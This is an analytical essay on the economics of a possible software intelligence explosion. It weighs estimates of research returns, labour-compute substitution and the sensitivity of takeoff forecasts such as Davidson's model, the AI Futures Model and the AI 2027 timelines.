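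Agent hours are also a poor measure of research. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such metrics. An experiment at METR suggests why. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task for which human contributors cost roughly $2,500 per 1% of improvement. The agents found gains cheaply at first, but Cunningham and colleagues report that progress flattened after a few thousand dollars. That curve comes from one run on one task. If it is typical, weighting inference by its cost will overstate how much inference adds to research effort and make r look too low.

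### Ho and Whitfill's objections

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways and argued that neither estimate deserved much trust. Measuring effort by the number of published papers on language processing gave a central value of 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. Measuring it by the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute spending gave 1.1 to 1.15, or just under 1. The technology is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how they measured effort.

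Their main objection is that these counts miss spillovers from other researchers. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out the researchers who developed that technique, and a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out everyone in universities. If effort outside the labs grew more slowly than effort inside them, total effort grew more slowly than the lab figures imply, and the true r is higher.

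This effect could be large. Tadepalli reports that the whole sector's research and engineering staff grows by about 23% a year. Dividing his efficiency estimate by that rate, instead of the leading labs' growth rate, raises r from 1.07 to about 4.4. Including experimental compute lowers r to 0.8. The sector-wide figure surely counts many people whose work never reaches a leading model, so 4.4 is too high, but there is no agreed way to decide how much of their work to include. Chan and colleagues add that a badly drawn boundary distorts r only if effort grows at different rates on either side of it, which seems to be the case here.

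The measures of output are also weak. Ho and Whitfill had one average growth rate for language models, with no year-by-year series, so they had to assume that progress was constant. The growth-ratio method also requires constant progress, so the data can't be used to check that condition. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress and broken the assumption.

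The separate values of λ and β are even less certain. The average λ across the three areas of AI that Ho and Whitfill studied is 1.40, above the research law's limit of 1. They hope that the ratio is more reliable than its parts, and it may be, but some projections use λ and β separately. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 to calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. With the same ratio but a λ of 0.6, it would take about three years.

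Other biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether they roughly cancel. Chan and colleagues note that software and compute grew together, so some of the gains credited to algorithms may have been possible only because of the extra compute, in which case r would be lower if compute stopped growing. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after pretraining, and counting them would raise r.

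### What the estimates still support

The central estimates that Tadepalli compares, including those from computer vision and chess, all lie between 0.8 and 4, so it is reasonable to run a model with values of r that extend at least two- or threefold either side of 1. The labs' record gives some support to a result that holds across that range, but none to a result that holds at 1.1 and fails at 0.9, because changing the definition of a researcher moves the estimate by more than that difference.

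The evidence that progress was not yet accelerating by itself is somewhat stronger, since even the most generous reading of the surveys fell short of the threshold. But it covers a period that began in February 2025, and the use of AI in research has since changed faster than these data can track. A company could repeat the calculation for each new model from its own accounts, which would be much more informative than a two-year average.

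These ratios all describe what happens when total research effort grows. In a software intelligence explosion, only AI labour would grow, while the compute for experiments stayed fixed. Ho and Whitfill adjusted their estimates for this using a standard assumption about how labour and compute combine, with compute making up about two-thirds of research spending. The adjustment cuts each estimate to about a third of its original value, which puts them all below 1.

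## Whether AI labour can replace compute

Ho and Whitfill cut the estimates to a third, but the right size for the cut depends on how well extra labour makes up for missing experiments. Their cut would be far too large if AI researchers could design experiments so well that they needed very few, and far too small if every new idea took a fixed amount of computing to test.

### A hundred times the labour

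Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (the same letter as Burtsev's frontier hardness, but unrelated to it). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, σ is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs would raise its ratio of compute to labour. The standard formula that uses it is the constant-elasticity production function, which gives research effort R as:

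R = [γ × E^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

E is experimental compute, L is labour, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^γ × L^(1−γ), which Ho and Whitfill used. Doubling both inputs doubles R for any value of σ.

The table starts with equal weights and both inputs at 1, then raises labour while compute stays at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 2× labour | Effort with 100× labour | Effort with unlimited labour | r needed to accelerate at 100× labour |
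|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 | 101 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no limit | 2 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | no limit | 1.1 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula reduces to 2/(1/E + 1/L). This is the speed of a job with two stages that initially take equally long, such as thinking of an experiment and then running it. A hundred times the labour makes the thinking almost instant, but the experiment takes as long as before, so no amount of labour can make the job go more than twice as fast. Any elasticity below 1 produces a similar ceiling, although it may be high.

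The last column applies once AI does all the labour. A 1% gain in efficiency then raises research effort by 1% times labour's current share of the effect, so progress accelerates only if r times that share is above 1. The share starts at a half in every row, so r must start above 2 for progress to accelerate. After labour grows a hundredfold, the share has fallen to 1% in the top row and risen to 91% in the bottom row. When the elasticity is below 1, the share keeps falling towards zero, so acceleration must eventually end unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve.

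The small differences in the second column make models hard to validate. Doubling the labour raises effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at 2, a gap that would be hard to detect in company data. With a hundred times the labour, the results at those two elasticities differ fifteenfold.

### Four labs, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, for AI companies. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. If the companies minimise their costs, σ is the slope of the line relating the logarithm of research compute per employee to the logarithm of the cost of an employee relative to compute.

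With total research compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 by Monte Carlo simulation. Chips had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the labs had bought far more compute per employee. An elasticity this high would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

Their other version replaces compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near the scale of its largest models. It gives an estimate of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 by simulation. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment on that scale rose faster than wages. The labs still spent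 a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers couldn't replace it.

Even with the larger standard errors, the two estimates are on opposite sides of 1, each more than two standard errors away. The conflict therefore comes mainly from a structural assumption about which input matters, and a bigger sample of the same kind might only make both estimates more precise. The first estimate is also less secure. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error above 0.6, when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices another way. They call these results qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling on what extra labour can achieve without more compute.

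The second estimate has a deeper problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of each company's training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although that is the input whose effect they were trying to measure. Training compute is also on both sides of the regression, since they use it to construct the outcome and then control for it. Relative prices can then explain only differences in headcount.

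The one-third figure may be wrong. If 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments, as Epoch AI estimates, the ratio was nine to one in favour of experiments. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, both slopes stay the same, but if labs changed over the decade how they split their compute, neither estimate is reliable.

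Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the version with experiments. If total compute were the right input, controlling for training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it did. However, they had built the outcome variable from training compute, so the control could have changed the estimate even if total compute were the right input. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. That seems right, and a modeller who cites only one of the two estimates determines the conclusion by that choice.

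### When some tasks still need people

Labour can grow a hundredfold in these formulas only if AI can do everything a human researcher does. Until then, people are scarce too. In the model by Tadepalli, AI can do a share α of research tasks and a fixed number of humans, L, do the rest. The tasks combine with an elasticity below 1, so a surplus of one task is a poor replacement for another. He proves that even if the supply of AI labour were unlimited, research capacity could not exceed:

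L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli takes his central elasticity of 0.61 from GATE. At that value, the bound is about 6 times the human-only level when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90%. The 90% figure drops to 100 times at an elasticity of 0.5 and to only 10 times near zero. He says that no estimate of this elasticity exists, treats Whitfill and Wu's results as indirect evidence, and uses a range from 0 to 0.83.

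The ceiling from human-only work rises as AI improves, unlike the ceiling from fixed compute. At the central elasticity, it rises about 6-fold each time the human-only share halves. Tadepalli estimates how fast that share is shrinking from the distribution of task lengths and the growth of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. He calculates that each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling about 11-fold, while acceleration requires the ceiling only to double. However, he fitted the long end of the distribution to only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the 95% interval for the returns on capability runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

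Both this condition and the one on efficiency held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulation runs. He says that this isn't the probability of an explosion, partly because experimental compute "appears nowhere in the model", so a company could get past the human limit and still be limited by compute.

### The argument that progress must stall

The case against a software-only acceleration has four premises:

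1. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments take compute.
2. The stock of compute is fixed while the acceleration lasts.
3. Labour is a poor substitute for experiments, so research effort has a ceiling.
4. Ideas get harder to find, so research effort that is stuck at a ceiling produces ever slower progress.

If these are all true, the acceleration stalls. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives many replies, most of them to the third premise. The evidence for that premise comes from other industries. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that this would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought puts economists' estimates between about 0.45 and 0.87. With equal weights, this range implies that unlimited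 AI labour could speed up progress by somewhere between 2 and 100 times.

Those estimates mostly come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. This undermines the evidence for a low ceiling but doesn't rule one out.

Forethought also argues that fixed compute doesn't fix the number of experiments, because if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the scale of the largest models matter, and that their number stays the same because better algorithms also make the largest models more demanding to match. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress hasn't slowed. If so,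 an elasticity of zero is hard to believe, because it implies that research effort fell too. But that comparison uses the whole world's chips, and the number of such experiments the leading labs can run may have been steadier.

Smaller experiments might also replace larger ones. If a run a thousandth of the size predicts the full-scale result, a lab can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a one-off gain like this doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To keep raising the limit that compute sets on research, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at extrapolating from small runs.

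The evidence is mixed on whether AI researchers could use small experiments to predict what works at frontier scale. Tadepalli reports that Gundlach and others traced a 6,930-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attribute a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on scale, and a factor of only about 2.6 to everything else. A lab that judged ideas by their benefit in small runs would have undervalued most of that progress. However, Gundlach's group reached these figures by extrapolating its comparisons to frontier scale, which is the skill AI researchers would need.

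Even a correct prediction may be useless without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If training compute is fixed, better algorithms stop helping once their quality exceeds it. This limits the use of discoveries, so it could stall progress even if labour perfectly replaced the compute used for experiments.

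A lab short of compute could shift towards research that needs less of it, such as better software around existing models or better-designed experiments. The production function assumes that progress needs every input, whereas Forethought suggests that there are several routes to better AI and only one has to stay open for progress to continue. As evidence, it cites the tendency for estimates of how easily labour and capital substitute for each other to be higher over longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that this happens because firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers might invent such methods in days or weeks. I find this the most persuasive reply, but it needs a low-compute route that keeps yielding gains, and the quick gains from an easy route may not last.

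Forethought's last major reply is that the ceilings are implausibly low. At an elasticity of 0.71, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make progress less than six times faster. In a survey it cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one. Their median guess was sixfold, already above that ceiling. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they point to something the formula leaves out. Estimates from other industries measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

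Forethought concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that the difference within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula suggests that it matters sooner, because with 1,000 times the labour, research effort rises about 10-fold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1. Projections that differ only in this parameter would then already differ threefold in speed. Forethought gives a "very tentative" 10–40% chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude in effective compute within a year without more hardware.

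### Measuring substitution directly

Cunningham and colleagues propose experiments in which a lab randomly varies how much labour and compute its teams get. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answer for doubling both would help separate the effect of substitution between labour and compute from that of duplicated work. But it is doubtful that anyone can distinguish a 33% gain from a 46% gain as reliably as this method requires.

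They also suggest using AI labour instead of human labour in the experiment, mainly to save money. A lab could then give some teams 100 times as much AI labour as others, with the same compute, and so test the range where the predictions are 2, 10 and 30. The result would apply to the models and the kind of research in the trial. It would also be a short-run figure, and if Jones is right about why elasticities rise over time, it would understate how well labour can replace compute once a lab has reorganised its research.

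## Which parameter values drive the results

The returns to research and the elasticity of substitution are both badly measured, but that only matters if a model's results depend on them. Sensitivity analysis checks this by changing a model's inputs and measuring how much the results change. The simplest version, one-at-a-time analysis, varies one input across its range and keeps the others at their central values. Global analysis varies all the inputs together, usually in a Monte Carlo simulation.

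### Nine runs

The earlier example of ten doublings in algorithmic efficiency shows what the one-at-a-time method misses. Suppose that r might be 0.8, 1 or 1.2, and that the first doubling might take 3, 6 or 12 months. With β still at 1, the ten doublings take this many months:

| r | First doubling takes 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 61 | 121 | 242 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
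| 1.2 | 17 | 35 | 70 |

From the centre of the table, changing r alone moves the result between 35 and 121 months, a factor of about 3.5. Changing the length of the first doubling alone moves it between 30 and 120 months, a factor of 4. The full range is 17 to 242 months, a factor of about 14, because both inputs can be unfavourable at once. Varying one input at a time would give a range of only about 30 to 121 months. The effect of r also depends on the length of the first doubling. Lowering r from 1 to 0.8 adds about 30 months if the first doubling takes three months, and 122 if it takes twelve.

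The usual global measure is the first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an output Y and an input X_i, it is:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Averaging Y over all the other inputs gives one average for each value of X_i. The index for X_i is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of Y. If the nine runs are equally likely, the averages for the three values of r are 141, 70 and 41 months, and the index is 0.41 for r and 0.47 for the length of the first doubling. The remaining 0.12 comes from the interaction between the two, which neither index includes.

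These numbers depend on the parameter ranges as well as the equation. If r could only be 0.95, 1 or 1.05, its index would fall from 0.41 to 0.05 with the same equation. So a low index can mean that a parameter hardly matters, or that the modeller was too sure of its value. Given the ranges, sensitivity analysis can rank the unknowns and so suggest what to measure first, but it can't show whether the ranges are right.

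### Davidson's 2023 model

Two inputs stand out in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. The training requirement is the compute needed to train AI that can readily do virtually all cognitive tasks, with a median of about 10^36 arithmetic operations using 2022 algorithms. It roughly determines when the transition to that AI happens. The effective-compute gap between that AI and AI that can do only 20% of the tasks roughly determines how long the transition lasts. On the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Davidson approximates this length as the gap divided by the average speed of progress.

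Davidson notes in his *Takeoff speeds report* that, for a fixed training requirement, a faster transition means a later arrival, because weaker systems do less beforehand to speed up research. He found no simple formula for the length of the transition once AI contributes to its own development, so he relied on a sensitivity analysis of the simulation.

In the *Monte Carlo analysis* published with the model, the median time from 20% to 100% automation is 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th of 12.5. The median year for AI that can do all the tasks is 2043, with a 10th percentile of 2029 and a 90th after 2100. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about the report, Davidson's distribution for the gap runs from one to nine orders of magnitude and is densest around four. If the gap were always crossed at the same speed, the longest transition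 would take nine times as long as the shortest. The simulated transitions differ about sixteenfold even between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so uncertainty about the speed must also contribute a lot.

It's harder to say exactly how much each parameter contributes. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls its own ranking of the parameters "superficial". It also includes a second Monte Carlo simulation that changes only the training requirement, using a more aggressive distribution, which suggests that Epoch thought this input deserved special attention.

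Changing the inputs can also expose odd behaviour in a model. In Davidson's model, raising the compute needed for full automation can bring forward the date when AI can automate 6% of tasks, which is when investment starts to rise sharply. This happens because the model derives the difficulty of the easiest tasks from the training requirement and the gap, so making the hardest tasks harder can make the easiest ones easier. Few people would choose that relationship deliberately, and anyone who looked only at the date of full automation would miss it.

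### The AI Futures Model

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model worked out when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating the growth of AI's time horizon on coding tasks. The developers' sensitivity analysis found that the date was very sensitive to three inputs:

- how much easier or harder each further doubling of the time horizon gets
- how long a doubling takes now
- the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need

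The speed of progress after that milestone depends most on a fourth input, how quickly AI's research taste (its judgment about which experiments to run and what to learn from them) improves with effective compute. Several other inputs, such as the gap in taste between top and median researchers, can also make the path to superintelligence take more than six and a half years.

The first input is the most troublesome. As METR pointed out, changing it alone can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The developers have a theoretical reason to expect the doublings to get easier. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, the time horizon must become infinite by some finite date, which can't happen through steady doubling. But that argument doesn't establish how soon the trend should bend upwards.

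The effect of this input also depends on the current doubling time. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the December version, one author reports that steady doubling would delay his forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If he also adopted the more recent doubling time of about four months, his forecast would be 2030. If the faster doubling time is correct, an analysis that varies one input at a time while using the slower doubling time would therefore greatly overstate how much the shape of the trend matters.

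Research taste has a similar problem. With the other author's median settings, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. Yet doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations. The chance of acceleration therefore depends heavily on how wide a range the author gave to a quantity that people have barely begun to measure.

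In August 2026, the group switched its preferred input from the time horizon to coding uplift, partly because disagreement about the shape of the time-horizon trend led to "vastly different predictions", according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The switch helps because the forecast is less sensitive to the uplift target. In the simplified three-number version, raising that target from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds only three and a half months to the 21-month wait. By contrast, the author who had doubts about the time horizon wasn't sure whether an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one month or 100 years. That gap is ten doublings, or more than three years at four months per doubling.

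The new method is still sensitive to some of its inputs. Shortening the doubling time from five months to 3.5, close to what the surveys of Anthropic's staff imply, cuts the wait to 15 months. If today's uplift were only 1.04, the low end of METR's estimates, the wait would be about 44 months, because uplift minus one would start at 0.04 and need more than four extra doublings.

METR's own model has only eight parameters. To test each one, its developer fixed it at a series of values, sampled the other seven from their ranges, and plotted the median year in which AI could automate 99% of AI research and development. The Sobol index uses a similar procedure, but with means instead of medians. Only two parameters mattered much: how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how much more efficient AI has to become to automate a given share of the remaining work. The median would pass 2036 only if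 one of these was near the top of its range or both were high.

The weight on labour relative to compute had little effect, because both inputs grow quickly in that model. The developer also thinks that making the two harder to substitute for each other would change little, since the ratio between them shifts only 10- to 100-fold. So the elasticity of substitution may hardly affect the date at which AI research is nearly automated, though it would matter a great deal in a software intelligence explosion, where compute is fixed.

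### Three years of progress in one

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, is probably the clearest example of how the ranges chosen for parameters determine a simulation's probabilities. The simulation starts when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed after that. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r−1)) times as long as the one before, where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if parallel labour doubles, and r measures the returns to cognitive labour alone. The value of r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero when software hits a ceiling.

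They ran a Monte Carlo simulation with these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the ceiling has a uniform distribution, so each year is equally likely. The other three parameters are log-uniform, so a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 4 and 8. Davidson and Houlden regard the first three as the key inputs and p as less important.

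They found a 57% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and an 18% chance that it would compress at least ten. They round these to 60% and 20%. A year of progress means a tenfold gain in effective compute, which in recent years has come about half from software and half from hardware. If hardware stays fixed, fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently.

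That makes it possible to check how much of the result comes from the feedback loop. Suppose there were no feedback, and software kept improving at its initial speed until it reached the ceiling. The chance of three years in one would then be the chance that the speed-up is at least 6. A log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32 puts that at ln(32/6)/ln(16), or 60%. The other outcomes follow in the same way:

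| Outcome | Same ranges, no feedback | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in 1 year | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 10% | 18% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 0% | 12% |

The best-known result is almost exactly what the range for the initial speed-up implies, because the runs that accelerate and the runs that fade roughly cancel out. Feedback matters much more for the extreme outcomes, which also depend most on the ends of the ranges.

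The range for the speed-up was a judgment. Davidson and Houlden estimated the speed-up in several ways, including surveys of a few AI researchers, and got 10, 15, 21 and 28 for systems like the one they simulate. They centred the range on 8 to be conservative. Moving the range up to 4–64, which would centre it near those estimates, would raise the no-feedback chance of three years of progress in one year from 60% to 85%. The full model gives a 41% chance of three years of progress in four months. Because doubling the initial speed makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast, this is also the chance of three years of progress in one year if every speed-up were a third as large. Cutting the speed-ups by two-thirds thus lowers the main result from 57% to 41%, a fairly modest drop for such a large cut.

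The claim that software progress will probably accelerate after the initial jump follows even more directly from its input. Progress accelerates at first exactly when r is above 1, and a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6 has 58% of its probability there. The result therefore depends entirely on where the range is centred. Davidson and Houlden chose the centre by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled it because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and raised it to about 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because the scale of the hardware would stop growing too, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen by 2030.

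Each step has some reasoning behind it, but several are large enough to change the conclusion. Without the doubling for capability, the median would be about 0.6, and the chance of acceleration would drop to 27% with the same threefold margin on either side. Without the cut for worsening returns, that chance would be 74%. Davidson and Houlden checked the capability step by counting only gains in running efficiency. This gave an r of 1 to 2, and they still thought a value above 1 fairly likely. However, the check left out the three downward adjustments that took the main estimate from 4 to 1.2. Applying them would lower the range to 0.3 to 0.6.

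The ceiling on progress determines the upper end of the results. One takeaway that Davidson and Houlden consider meaningful is that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times faster without a major paradigm shift. No run could have contradicted this, because no run could contain more than 16 years of progress. The 40% of runs with a ceiling below ten years couldn't produce ten years of progress at any speed. The case for a 16-year maximum rests on guesses about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of human learning, such as a 3- to 30-fold gain from fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm.

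Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. It gave a 59% chance of three years of progress in one year and a 32% chance of ten. They concluded that their main message held, though the ten-year figure had nearly doubled. Because this version starts earlier, they had also raised the ranges for r and the distance to the ceiling, and they suspected that the higher ranges caused the increase. That seems likely, but the equations also changed, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

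They acknowledged most of this. They write that at most one significant figure should be taken seriously, and that the massive uncertainty in the inputs "flows right through to the results". They describe the ceiling as especially uncertain, and they published a web tool where readers can enter their own values.

Critics still objected that the paper was far too elaborate for its evidence. One asked why better learning algorithms should give a 3- to 30-fold gain and not a 300-fold or three-million-fold one. A co-author replied that the model was only four lines of code and that the paper was long because it examined each input in several ways. The co-author conceded that the 3- to 30-fold range was especially poorly grounded and that the real uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider than the simulation allowed, so a better range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.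 The co-author did not consider this a flaw in the model, however, and argued that dropping the Monte Carlo simulation would have hidden the assumptions and made the predictions worse.

That is a good defence of writing the assumptions down, but the concession still affects the percentages. A wider range for the ceiling would probably raise the 18% for ten years of progress in one year, and change the 57% for three years much less. The lowest ceiling in the simulation already allows six years of progress, so the three-year result depends mostly on the speed-up and on r.

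## Which modelling choices drive the results

A better range for the ceiling would have improved Davidson and Houlden's percentages, but they would still have depended on the equations the two had chosen. Every run of a Monte Carlo simulation uses the same equations, so an error in one of them affects every run, and the spread of the results doesn't reveal it. The choice of an equation or mechanism is a structural assumption, distinct from the choice of parameter values within it. To find out how much a structural assumption matters, a modeller has to replace it and rerun the model.

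### Two equations that agree until compute stops growing

The conventional equation for capability is C = A × T, algorithmic efficiency times training compute. Cunningham and colleagues set it beside the extreme case described earlier, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to make use of them. With units chosen so that everything starts at 1, the two equations give:

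| Stage | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both grow tenfold | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Both grow tenfold again | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| T stays fixed, A grows 100-fold | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The equations agree exactly in the first three rows, so data from a period when algorithms and compute grew together can't distinguish them. In the last row, which describes a software intelligence explosion, the first equation gives a hundredfold gain and the second gives none. However wide a range a modeller puts on the growth of A, every run of the first equation in which A grows will show a gain, and the stalled outcome will have a probability of zero.

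The choice also affects how to interpret past data. Suppose the second equation is true and algorithms have got ahead of compute. Dividing capability by compute to estimate A then gives only T, and growth in compute will look like algorithmic progress.

The threshold of 15% more research effort per ECI point depends on this too. If better algorithms raised the score only half as much as the equivalent increase in compute, the threshold would be about 31%. Under the second equation, with algorithms ahead of compute, no amount of research effort would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues regard the effect of better algorithms on capability as the best-measured term in their condition, but researchers have measured the effect of compute, not of algorithms.

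Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how far the value of a better algorithm depends on scale. They trained small language models, removed modern techniques one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to predict text equally well. Most techniques cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so multiplying improvements together is a structural assumption that can fail.

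In a comparison at different sizes, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. In logarithmic terms, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the Transformer, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training data.

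The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformers in these experiments had 29 million parameters. The total is about half the 6,930-fold figure that Tadepalli quoted from the same group. Researchers have also spent little effort tuning LSTMs for large scale, so better tuning might close some of the gap.

Still, the finding that A has no single value looks fairly solid. By these estimates, a developer limited to 10^16 operations would have gained perhaps 20-fold from better algorithms, less than hardware gained in a decade. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same kind of Transformer with more compute every year. Its algorithmic efficiency seems to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a constant twofold advantage when measured against a plain Transformer. A simulation that used the 63% figure and then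 froze compute would project gains from algorithms that nobody had improved.

None of this establishes the min equation. The 3,360-fold figure compares old and new algorithms at the same budget, so a lab with a 2023-sized budget since 2012 would have gained all of it without buying more chips. But it is doubtful that a lab with a small, fixed budget would have found the same algorithms, because they show smaller gains in small runs.

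Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Labs may have looked for algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With fixed compute, they would have had no reason to look for such algorithms and no way to test them. They might instead have found ways to get more out of small training runs, as university labs already do to some extent.

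This seems plausible, but it can't be tested against the record of the leading labs, since their compute was growing throughout. Universities, however, have had a reason to look for small-run improvements all along. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gains at small scale below 100-fold, even after adding outside estimates for better data and other techniques. This suggests that such improvements are harder to find, but the evidence is weak because a survey of techniques that became standard would miss any that the leading labs had no use for.

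### The curve in the AI 2027 timelines model

In *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an AI company develops a "superhuman coder" in 2027. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. This milestone is somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) provided the model behind the date.

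The simpler of their two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon, here the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. It started at 15 minutes and assumed an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland thought ten years. They gave a 45–50% probability to steady doubling, 10% to slowing growth, and 40–45% to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

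The waiting times below assume 2,000 working hours a year. They leave out both any speed-up from AI doing research and the extra months allowed for making the AI cheap and fast.

| How the doubling time changes | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| Shrinks by 10% with every doubling | 29 | 37 |
| Stays at 4.5 months up to a one-month horizon, then shrinks by 10% each time | 45 | 66 |

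The two forecasters' targets differ by a factor of 80. Reaching the higher target takes only eight months longer if each doubling is faster than the last, but more than two years longer if the doubling time stays constant.

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued that the form of this curve largely fixed the answer and had little support. When doubling times shrink this way, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years from any starting point. If AI today could only do tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, the model would still reach a ten-year horizon in 45 months, compared with 37 from its original starting point.

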